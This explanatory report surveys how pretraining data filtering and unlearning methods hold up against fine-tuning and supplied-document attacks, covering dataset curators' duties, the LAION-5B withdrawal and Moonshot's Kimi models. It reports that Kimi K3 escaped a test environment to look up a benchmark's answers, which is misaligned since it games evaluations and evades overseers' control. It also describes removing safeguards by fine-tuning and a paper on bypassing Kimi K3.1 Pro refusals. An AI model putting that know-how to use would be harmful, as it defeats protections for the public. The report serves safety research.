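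*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its researchers used NPO to lower Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's biology questions to 26%. Training on 60 examples from the forget set raised the score to 63%, almost exactly what Łucki and colleagues had measured in the untouched model. When the researchers added their own method to NPO, the same attack raised the score to only 36%, though training on 60 examples is a very short attack.

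*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the problem to models learning to suppress knowledge instead of losing it, and reports a method that resists retraining better with almost no loss of general ability. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, mentions another technique that reportedly matches TAR, an earlier tamper-resistant method, with much less computing power. TAR is a weak baseline, though. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because earlier tests had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and made models less fluent.

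Defences also tend to do better in their inventors' tests than in other researchers' tests. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, papers on defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best of them last for several hundred steps of training. (A step is one adjustment of the model's weights, based on a small batch of text.) Methods that last longer usually damage the model's fluency and general knowledge.

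### Filtered models hold out longer

O'Brien and colleagues ran the fullest comparison between filtering and circuit breaking. Before any tampering, the two worked about equally well. Circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more when the model could see the answer options, and filtering lowered them slightly more when it could not. Neither harmed general abilities much.

The team then fine-tuned all the models on the worrying papers they had used to build their filter. They ran the attack four times on each model, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. None of the earlier studies they surveyed reported more than 3,000 steps. Circuit breaking failed early. The filtered models learned more slowly and, according to O'Brien's own summary, were still well below the unfiltered model at the end. The team puts filtering's advantage over post-training methods at more than a factor of ten.

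The difference was even clearer when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Many companies fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, so a company could remove circuit breaking without meaning to and might then share the resulting model.

Filtering alone did not perform best in every test. When the researchers disturbed the filtered models' activations directly, the models' scores rose substantially if the answer options were visible, but not if they were hidden. The researchers therefore suspect that the models had become better at multiple-choice tests without learning any biology. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted this attack better than models with filtering alone, and also did better against prompts containing a series of worked examples.

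The team calls its results a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, since someone may find a stronger attack. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the comparison itself may be unreliable. A neural network can have many sets of weights that give identical answers but respond differently to further training. Switching from one set to another takes little compute and no data.

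Rosati and colleagues tried this on the strongly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. After 293 steps of training on WMDP biology, the unfiltered model got 68.9% of the training material right and the filtered one 58.5%. When they first rewrote the filtered model's weights in an equivalent form, it reached 69.3%. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights could also make it learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance against an attacker who accounts for the effect of such rewrites.

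Their numbers don't fully support that conclusion. On questions held back from training, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0%, against 60.0% for the unfiltered model in its original form. Some of the gap survived, but with only three runs each and a spread of up to five points, it is hard to say how much. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack was also about 34 times as long as this one. Still, the result makes it risky to treat "10,000 steps" as a property of filtering in general, because the number depends on the attacker's skill.

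### What fifty dollars buys

Ten thousand steps also sounds like more than it is. O'Brien and colleagues' four attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor-hours in all:

34 ÷ 4 = 8.5 processor-hours per attack, on average

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* gives a slightly higher estimate for the more expensive kind of attack, which updates all the model's weights. The estimate is about 10 processor-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour. The paper's own attacks on protein models cost up to about $80.

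That paper treats O'Brien and colleagues' attack as a full recovery, which doesn't fit O'Brien's summary. If the summary is right, a $50 attack recovers a substantial part of the missing knowledge but not all of it. The difference matters little in practice, since an attack ten times as long would cost $500. O'Brien and colleagues also argue that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands.

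The $50 does not include the cost of obtaining suitable documents. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, though an attacker's data would cost less because part of that money went on writing test questions. O'Brien and colleagues guess that good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert input. They add that genuinely dangerous material may be harder to put together than WMDP's stand-ins.

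The main practical difference between filtering and the methods that come after training is what an attacker needs to undo them. RMU and refusal training leave the knowledge in the model, so an attacker can undo them with almost any text. Undoing filtering requires the attacker to supply the missing knowledge, so how long it lasts depends on how hard the removed material is to gather.

Recovering the filtered material may not be hard for some subjects. Many of the pages that a filter removes from a web crawl will still be online, and an attacker would need expertise to find the useful ones but no new research. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents that their filter had removed. A curator who published such a collection, even for transparency, would save an attacker most of the search.

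Nobody has measured how much the work of gathering data hinders attackers. O'Brien and colleagues say that the link between the effort put into a dataset and the damage done by training on it is poorly understood. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear whether data is a meaningful bottleneck. If attackers need only a few hundred well-chosen documents, the estimate of tens of thousands of dollars is far too high. The tests so far provide little evidence on this, because O'Brien and colleagues gave their attackers the whole collection.

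### Training against the removed documents

A filter discards documents that a developer could use. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi trained models on a filtered corpus and, at regular intervals, trained them against some of the removed documents. These extra steps adjusted the weights so that the models became worse at predicting the removed text, the reverse of what ordinary training does.

Like Rathi and Radford, they tried to remove medicine and keep biology, in models of 113 million to about one billion parameters. A classifier ranked web documents by medical content. The researchers removed the highest-ranked documents, up to 20% of all tokens, and took the text for the extra steps from the top 5%. They ran one extra step for every 50 steps of normal pretraining.

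To measure tamper resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. These are the figures for the largest models:

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with filtering alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1× |
| RMU added to the filtered model | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
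| Filtering single tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20× |

The advantage grew with model size. At 113 million parameters, DETER needed only three times as many tokens as filtering, while RMU needed around 1.4 times as many at every size. Before any fine-tuning, the largest DETER model was much worse than a filtered one at medical questions and slightly worse at biology. It predicted general text almost as well as an unfiltered model.

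Every model caught up with the unfiltered one during the attacks. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the token counts are tiny in absolute terms. Two million tokens is roughly the length of fifteen long books, and 0.10 million is less than one long book.

The attack overcame filtering after 0.10 million tokens here, while O'Brien and colleagues' models were still behind after 305 million, but the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the wording of medical papers, and a model can probably learn much of that from the style and vocabulary of a few dozen of them. O'Brien and colleagues asked about specific facts, which a model has to learn one by one. The models in *DETER* were also much smaller. On tests of medical knowledge, the DETER models stayed behind the filtered ones until the end of the attack, but models with token filtering caught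 up with DETER.

Filtering mistakes do more damage under this method. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless document, the model may not get to learn from it and may then be trained against it as well. Hazardous documents that the classifier misses stay in the training data, and the extra steps offset them only if the effect of those steps spreads beyond the documents they use.

Only the developer can carry out DETER's extra steps, since they happen during pretraining, but the steps require the documents that filtering removed. A developer who starts from a corpus that someone else has cleaned has nothing to train against unless the curator kept the deleted text and will share it privately. At the smallest model size, the method worked better with filtering than without. Glarou and Jaggi expect filtering to matter more in larger models, which might have room to learn the medical text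 despite the extra steps.

### Documents that the user supplies

In all these attacks, the attacker tries to put knowledge into a model's weights. They could instead supply documents in the prompt or through a search tool, which requires no training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering still works when a model is given the relevant information in its prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of one of the worrying papers. They asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. When the models saw only the questions, the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one. When they also saw the abstracts, all of them did well.

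Circuit breaking did help here. A model with this protection often failed to pick the right answer even when the abstract in its prompt contained it. Circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes text on a subject, whether the facts come from memory or from the prompt. Filtering only affects memory, so the two methods cover different weaknesses, and the team recommends using them together.

But none of the models, including those with both protections, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. The earlier results suggest this is because fine-tuning quickly removes circuit breaking, and the filtered model that remains can still use the information in the documents.

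The test was easy for the models because each abstract held the answer to a single question. Real work would involve finding the right papers, noticing which ones conflict and filling in what they leave out. Human experts search the web better than novices, so a model that knows a field may also make better use of documents about it than one that doesn't. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* raises this possibility and says nobody has tested it directly in large models. If this is true, filtering would still limit a model that has a search tool, though less than it limits a model without one.

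For closed-weight models, the weakness can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use research only when a trusted scientist is using it. The company would not need a second, less filtered model, but it would have to stop untrusted users from giving the model their own documents, which it could do only because it controls the service.

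### O'Brien's second thoughts

By autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien had become more worried about how people were using this research, and feared that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models. An attacker can still fine-tune such a model or give it hazardous documents, and the *Deep Ignorance* paper had reported both problems. In hindsight, O'Brien thought the paper had been too optimistic because it stressed what filtering can do, when it should have stressed that filtering alone is insufficient once the weights are public.

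O'Brien also withdrew the team's 2025 argument, one of the replies to Jerry Wei, that a person with a search tool could read the documents without a model's help. O'Brien now thinks the argument was based too much on the chatbots of the time. O'Brien knows how to program but still gets enormous help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, someone who already has the right papers could still gain a lot from a model that can work through them.

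In the software example, an agent can do nearly all of the work on a computer. Biology also requires laboratory skills, so the gain there may be smaller. But the old argument rested on the assumption that models mainly save people the trouble of looking things up, which is a poor description of current agents in any field.

O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time, then fail as models become more capable. A robust method would have to stop an open-weight model from learning the hazardous material and from reasoning about it when a user supplies it. O'Brien thinks developing such a method requires new science more than larger versions of known techniques, and wants the developers of open-weight models to fund that work now. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which O'Brien co-wrote, reports no defence that both survives tampering and works when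 a user supplies hazardous documents.

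## What can dataset curators do best?

Curators can offer protection from models whose developers never think about hazardous knowledge. If a small company trains on a corpus from which a curator has removed hazardous virology, its model will lack that material, even if the company has no safety staff and has never heard of the filter. Curators can also save other developers work. Most developers could run a filter themselves, but working out what it should look for takes a lot of effort, and a curator can do that once for everyone.

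### One filter for many models

If the curators of a popular corpus added a hazard filter, it would spread as developers reused the corpus. Baack found that developers keep reusing a handful of filtered versions of Common Crawl, especially Alphabet's C4 and the web portion of EleutherAI's Pile. They do this partly so that they can compare their models with earlier ones. BigScience, a research collaboration that built an open multilingual model in 2021 and 2022, assembled its own training data but still added a filtered copy of Common Crawl, because leaving it out might have invalidated those comparisons.

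A curator's filter would mainly reach smaller developers, since the largest companies have their own crawlers and private data. It would therefore miss some of the models for which the choice of training data matters most, such as the open-weight models Meta has released.

Outsiders can also check a public corpus for filtering mistakes, which they can't do with a company's private corpus. C4's makers removed every page that contained a word from a crowdsourced list of obscenities, and they released the corpus both with and without its filters, which let researchers show that the list, which mostly targets pornography, had also removed harmless pages from LGBTQIA+ communities.

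Developers have also become less open about their filters. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models and datasets. They found that the reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and several others don't mention harm filters, while the report on Google's Gemma covers them in a few general sentences. In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues attribute companies' silence to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits, and say that EleutherAI has no need to hide how it trains its models.

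### What sharing a filter saves

O'Brien and colleagues ran their filter in about 1.5 days on 80 H100s, the Nvidia processors on which they also trained their models. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, that comes to about $11,500:

1.5 days × 24 hours × 80 processors = 2,880 processor-hours

2,880 × $4 = $11,520

The team estimated that filtering used 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training. But it took 18% as much rented processor time as training one model, which took 15,632 processor-hours. Part of the filter only looks up words, which doesn't need an H100, so a better-organised run would probably cost less.

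The cost also depends on how much text there is. If it rises in proportion, the same filter would cost roughly this much on larger collections:

| Text to filter | Tokens | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| O'Brien and colleagues' training data | 0.55 trillion | $11,500 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | $80,000 |
| FineWeb | 15 trillion | $314,000 |
| The raw pool behind DCLM (ten years of Common Crawl) | 240 trillion | $5 million |

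Anyone with the budget to train a model on all of FineWeb can also afford to filter it first. Filtering the raw pool that DCLM-Baseline was drawn from would cost 63 times as much as filtering DCLM-Baseline itself, and most of the extra money would be spent on text that a quality filter would discard anyway. So the makers of cleaned corpora are in a better position to filter for hazards than Common Crawl is.

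Sharing the filtering run itself saves little. The larger saving comes from the labelled examples that show a filter what to look for. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Suppose ten developers want to filter the same 550 billion tokens, and take $200,000 as the price of the labels:

| Arrangement | Total cost |
| --- | --- |
| Each developer makes its own labels and runs its own filter | $2,115,200 |
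| They share one set of labels, and each runs its own filter | $315,200 |
| A curator makes the labels and filters the corpus once | $211,520 |

Sharing the labels accounts for about 95% of the total saving. The real share is lower, because the $200,000 also paid for test questions and for material on subjects other than biology. But if the biology labels cost only $50,000, sharing them would still account for about 81%.

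Researchers can already get labels this way by applying for WMDP's collection of worrying papers. A curator could offer the same for other hazardous subjects without deleting anything from a corpus.

Curators could also pay to test a filter once and publish the results. Training one model with the filter and one without would cost about $125,000 at the same hourly price. However, a developer training a much larger model could not assume that the results would apply to it.

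Shared labels only help developers who use them. A company that has never considered hazardous knowledge won't run a filter even if someone gives it one. To change that company's model, the curator has to delete the hazardous text from the dataset.

### What public corpora remove now

The makers of the main public corpora describe few filters for hazardous knowledge. Ai2 removed text from Dolma that a small classifier flagged as hate speech. Mendu and colleagues audited Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, and classed between 2.1% and 4.1% of the pages as toxic. Their categories cover hatred, misinformation, sexual content, self-harm and illegal activity such as fraud, so the figures are weak evidence of how much information about weapons the corpora contain.

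Stranisci and Hardmeier sorted the methods in their survey into eight kinds, including word lists, lists of banned websites and toxicity classifiers. None of the eight is specifically for weapons knowledge. However, they searched the reports for words such as "toxic", "hate" and "stereotype", so they could easily have missed a filter for virology.

DCLM contains text on the subjects O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove. Even their most lenient filter flagged 0.94% of DCLM's documents, or about 3.9 million.

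Common Crawl does the least, on principle. In the mid-2023 interview with Baack, its director also objected to rules that would allow people but not machines to read a web page. Baack did not expect this position to change, even though the organisation was raising money and hiring.

The director's example of a researcher who measures hate speech is a good reason to keep a complete archive. It is a weaker reason to publish the archive without labels, because labels would make that researcher's work easier. Baack suggests that Common Crawl could at least publish evaluations of how much toxic material its crawls contain. Labelling every page for hazards would be a bigger commitment. At the rate estimated above, labelling an average year of crawls would cost about $500,000, which is a lot for such a small organisation.

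### The LAION-5B precedent

The best-documented case of a curator withdrawing harmful material involves LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.8 billion captioned links to images, published by LAION, a nonprofit that makes open datasets. LAION (2023) explained that it took the links from Common Crawl and filtered them, and that it did not host the images. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), the makers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen have disclosed training on parts of the list.

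In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included child sexual abuse material. The observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes how the researchers compared fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse images, so that nobody had to look at them. They found hundreds of matches.

Openness made this investigation possible but did not make anyone act quickly. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported that developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April. 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility that their datasets contained such material. LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of Stanford's findings from the press one day before publication, although the researchers had known for weeks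 or months.

LAION withdrew the dataset on the day of the report. Over the next eight months it obtained 16.2 million fingerprints of known abuse images and links from British and Canadian child-protection organisations, along with another list from Thiel. It found 2,236 suspect links, many of them probably dead, and released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B in August 2024. Researchers have to give their affiliation to download it.

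LAION could not clean the copies that other people already had. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images unless they had taken "extraordinary measures" to avoid them. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford group wanted everyone with a training set built from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned. LAION asked for much the same, but neither organisation could enforce its request.

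LAION could not withdraw the models already trained on its data either. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion stayed on the model-sharing site Hugging Face until the company Runway removed it, the day before LAION announced the cleaned dataset. Stanford had called that version the most popular model for making explicit images. Stability AI, another company behind Stable Diffusion, told reporters that it had filtered LAION's data before training, which a developer can do whether or not the curator has filtered the data first.

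Other withdrawn datasets have also stayed in circulation. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites a study of three image collections that their makers had retracted, DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images. All three remained available through file-sharing sites and in derived datasets, and researchers used them hundreds of times in papers published months after the retractions. Some of those researchers may not have known about the retractions. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends version numbers and a clear warning at the address where people used to find the data. These would inform honest users, but they wouldn't stop someone who wants the hazardous text from keeping an old copy or crawling the web again.

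Hazardous knowledge would be harder to remove than these images were. Child-protection organisations have spent years compiling lists of known abuse images, and a program can compare an image's fingerprint with those lists without interpreting the image. No comparable list exists for weapons-related biology. The fingerprints LAION used also match only exact copies of a file, so they would miss a laboratory method that someone had reworded.

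Without such lists, LAION would have had to rely on its image classifier, which had scored most of the known abuse images at least 0.95 out of 1 for being unsafe. LAION also removed all other items that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious words in their text. This removed 65 million items, about 29,000 for each suspect link. A text filter based on subject matter may likewise remove mostly harmless material.

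### Mistakes that every model inherits

A mistake in a developer's filter affects only that developer's models, but a mistake in a curator's filter leaves the same gap in every model trained on the corpus, so users can't avoid it by switching between those models. Baack warns against relying on a few default versions of Common Crawl, even if their filters improve.

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured one side effect of filters for offensive text. They took five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from an August 2024 crawl and searched them for names of people. By matching the names to a database of 10.8 million people, they sorted the mentions by gender and by whether the person had a Western or a post-colonial background. They then applied seven filters and counted the losses. These are the results for four of them:

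| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's hate-speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter modelled on pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filtering affects women most holds only for the harm filters. Dolma's classifier, for example, removed mentions of Western women three times as often as mentions of Western men. The quality filters removed far more text and affected men more, so a curator worried about who disappears from a corpus should look at the quality filter first.

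A weapons filter would make different mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed ordinary pages that mentioned COVID-19, and most of its removals from a set of question-and-answer sites also looked like errors. It may also have misjudged translation exercises, because the team had trained its classifier only on English. If DCLM's makers adopted this filter unchanged, models from many developers would be worse at answering questions about the pandemic, and their users would have no obvious way to find out why.

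O'Brien and colleagues worry more about filtering too little than too much, because their filters barely changed the models' general scores. That is reasonable for a single research model. Curators have more reason to be cautious about removing too much, because they cannot know what people will use the corpus for.

People who work on defence would also lose material. Mendu and colleagues try to prevent this by separating "toxic" pages, which promote harm, from "topical" ones, which discuss it. They would keep a tutorial on ethical hacking and remove a guide to financial fraud. This distinction depends on the writer's intent, so it is a poor guide to hazardous knowledge. A paper on how a virus becomes more transmissible may be well-meant and still be just what an attacker needs.

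Researchers who study filtering also need unfiltered text to train a comparison model. A curator who filters the public version of a corpus should therefore keep a complete copy for researchers who can show why they need it.

### The list of what is missing

Anyone who has two versions of a public corpus can compare them and see what the curator took out. If the curator removed only hazardous documents, the comparison produces a ready-made collection of them.

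It matters a great deal whether curators filter out hazardous text before or after a corpus's first release. DCLM's curators kept less than 2% of their raw pool. If they had removed hazardous text before the first release, anyone comparing the corpus with the raw crawl would have found that text scattered among trillions of tokens of menus, duplicates and bad writing. If they removed it now, comparing the new release with the old one would show only the documents the hazard filter caught.

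When LAION cleaned LAION-5B, people with old copies needed to know which links to delete, but a list of those links would have led straight to abuse images. LAION instead had them compare their copies with the new version, from which it had also removed tens of millions of other items. LAION considers this safe because the few illegal links are mixed in with so many others.

Hiding hazardous text among harmless documents would work less well, since an attacker could run a classifier over the removed documents and read those with the highest scores. A more selective filter leaves much more harmless text for ordinary users, but it also makes the attacker's search much easier because it removes fewer harmless documents along with the hazardous ones. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed about 35 million documents from the pretraining data, while their most selective filter would have removed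 about 3.9 million.

O'Brien and colleagues withheld the removed documents as a precaution and released their training data only in unfiltered form, so there is no filtered version to compare it with. They printed a random sample of 100 of their 6,178 blocklist terms, but terms such as "vertebrate cells" and "microcephaly" reveal little. Withholding the documents protects only partly, because the unfiltered data and the filtering code are public. Someone with suitable labelled papers could build a similar filter and collect the documents it flags.

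Labels carry the same risk as deletions. If a curator published a hazard score for every document, anyone could sort the corpus to find the most hazardous ones. It is safer to give the labels only to people who apply for them, as WMDP does with its collection of papers. Restricting access sacrifices some of the openness that makes public corpora attractive, since outsiders can't judge a filter without seeing what it removed. A curator could let a few independent reviewers see the removed text, but everyone else would have to trust the reviewers.

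### Should curators have to filter?

One reason to place a duty on curators is that each party can easily pass responsibility to another. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* describes someone who found their medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal. One of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. Common Crawl likewise leaves classification to its users, many of whom use a corpus that someone else filtered for a different purpose. A duty would make curators responsible, and each of their decisions affects many models. It might also lead them to act sooner, since LAION had its own filters and public warnings but withdrew its dataset only after the Stanford report.

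However, a strict duty would fall on the organisations that have the least money and are the most open. LAION accepts full accountability for the accuracy of what it publishes, but says that a nonprofit with limited resources cannot fix the public web alone. An inspector can examine a public corpus line by line, but not data that a company never publishes. Curators might respond by publishing less. *Multimodal datasets* criticised an earlier LAION dataset for misogynistic and pornographic content, but still urged LAION to keep it available to researchers. It argued that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backward, and that large private datasets probably do more harm than good.

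A duty to delete hazardous text also assumes that curators know which text to delete, and a curator that trains no models can't check whether it chose correctly. Smaller obligations avoid this problem, such as requiring curators to describe their filters, number their dataset versions, put a warning where a withdrawn dataset used to be, and give outsiders a private way to report dangerous material. None of this requires much computing power, and private reporting might have helped LAION, which first heard of Stanford's findings from journalists.

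Curators can also set conditions for using their data. Baack suggests that Common Crawl change its terms of use to require anyone who trains a language model on its archive to credit it, or even to disclose how they filtered the text. Common Crawl could easily write such a rule, but it would have trouble enforcing it against a developer that keeps its training data secret.

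## What can model developers do best?

A developer can filter everything its model learns from, while a curator can filter only the text it publishes. The developer can also test whether the filter worked and add other safeguards if it did not. In October 2026 Moonshot AI, a large Chinese developer, described its own filtering in unusual detail. It had removed hacking-related material from the later stages of training an open-weight model, but the model still solved four fifths of the tasks in Moonshot's own exploit-writing test.

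### Data that no curator handles

Public web text is only part of what a model learns from. Developers also license books and news archives, generate synthetic text with language models, and sometimes train on the answers of a competitor's model. Filtering a web corpus doesn't remove hazardous knowledge from these other sources.

Filtering the corpus also leaves reinforcement learning unchanged. In this stage of post-training, the model repeatedly attempts tasks that only the developer chooses, and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. A model that practises repairing programs this way may also get better at breaking them, even if its corpus never contained a description of an attack.

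Unlike a curator testing a small model, a developer can also keep a full-size version trained without the filter and compare it with the real product.

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey of developers' practice by the research organisation GovAI, covers five kinds of safeguard: pretraining data filtering, post-training techniques, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before deployment. A dataset curator can carry out only the first, because the others require a model. The evaluations help a developer decide on what terms to release a model.

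OpenAI combined filtering with evaluation for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to the model card, the company reused its GPT-4o filters to remove CBRN-related text from the pretraining data. To simulate an attacker, it then fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach the level it classes as high risk. Anthropic reported filtering the training data for Claude Opus 4 the same year. Neither company disclosed enough for outsiders to tell how much the filtering contributed.

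### Kimi K3, before the filter

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it first. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests.

The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each milestone towards arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker likes on the target. The second simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table adds some figures from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

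| Model | ExploitBench score | Flaws exploited fully, out of 41 | Average step reached, out of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking | 24.4% | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 | 17 |
| Leading US closed-weight models | 76.2% | 20 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the closed models, though it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one would be harder to attack. The institutes had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but they did not need to for K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the tasks.

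The Decoder suggests that K3 was weak at hacking because of where its training data came from. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Fable, an Anthropic model. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of hacking. If this is right, Anthropic's deployment safeguards also unintentionally filtered another company's training data.

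The explanation depends on an unproven accusation, and Moonshot's next model suggests a simpler one. K3 may just have had too little practice.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on post-training, mostly reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects. According to Maier's (2026) summary of the company's account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced this ability to security-related text in the general midtraining data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning mix. It removed security-related material from both for the version it meant to release, but kept the general coding tasks.

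Moonshot then ran both versions on an internal test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with the software's protections switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other models.

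| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released, with the material removed | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The extra training raised the score by 57.2 points, and removing the security material took back 9.5 of them:

9.5 ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 0.17

The removal undid about one sixth of the increase, and even that figure is uncertain. The four scores match 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks out of 21, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a small multiple of that number. If it has 21, the filtered model failed four tasks and the unfiltered one failed two, and two runs of the same model could differ by that much.

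Moonshot's test also seems to have been easier than the governments'. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on a third of Moonshot's tasks but on none of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. An 81% score on one test therefore isn't comparable to a 76% score on the other.

The removal probably did so little for at least two reasons. K3.1 Pro started from a fully pretrained model, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about security from its original corpus. The general coding tasks that Moonshot kept also teach a model to read unfamiliar code closely and notice mistakes, which is most of what an attacker does.

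The test also supplied the source code and a hint, so it measured skill more than memory. Filtering mainly removes precise facts, as in O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiments, and writing exploits depends less on such facts. An agent with an internet connection also wouldn't be limited to what it learned in training. Constantin reports that in August, K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

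A more thorough developer would also have filtered the pretraining corpus. That requires training a new base model, which costs far more than changing the later stages, and the new model might be worse at programming.

### What testers found after release

Moonshot explained its decision by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier writes that Moonshot ranked K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The company also argued that open models help defenders, for example by letting more organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review.

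Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on schedule, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that anyone could download them from Hugging Face. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June, although neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

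These results are consistent with Moonshot's claim to be behind the closed frontier. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, and it finds that the gap has broadly held. But the best open model is now much better at hacking than the best one was in July. A rule that compares each release with the closed frontier lets open models become more dangerous for as long as closed ones do.

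The rule also treats open and closed models as if attackers could use them equally freely. Anthropic can monitor Mythos 5, but nobody monitors private copies of K3.1 Pro, so the open model could be more useful to an attacker even if it were somewhat less capable.

K3.1 Pro has refusal training and refuses nearly all direct requests for help with an attack. But Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that these refusals were easy to get around, for chemical and biological weapons as well as hacking.

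Undoing Moonshot's filter would take more equipment than undoing the one in *Deep Ignorance*. TechNode reports that K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active at a time. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes, so an attacker would need at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes each just to load them. The computation would still be cheap. K3.1 Pro has 15 times as many active parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models, so an attack that cost $50 on those models might cost about $750, plus the overhead of running many processors together. An attacker may not bother, since the released model scores at most a few tasks below the unfiltered one.

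None of the outside results show how much difference the filtering made, because only Moonshot has the unfiltered version. AISI could test only the model Moonshot released.

### Keeping knowledge for vetted users

Many people have a legitimate need for the knowledge that a filter removes. A developer that serves its own model can try to give that knowledge only to them.

The simplest approach is for developers to keep a filtered model for the public and a fuller one for registered scientists, as Rathi and Radford, and Kyle O'Brien, have proposed. Anyone who steals the public model gets nothing dangerous, provided the filter worked, so the developer needs to guard only the fuller model closely.

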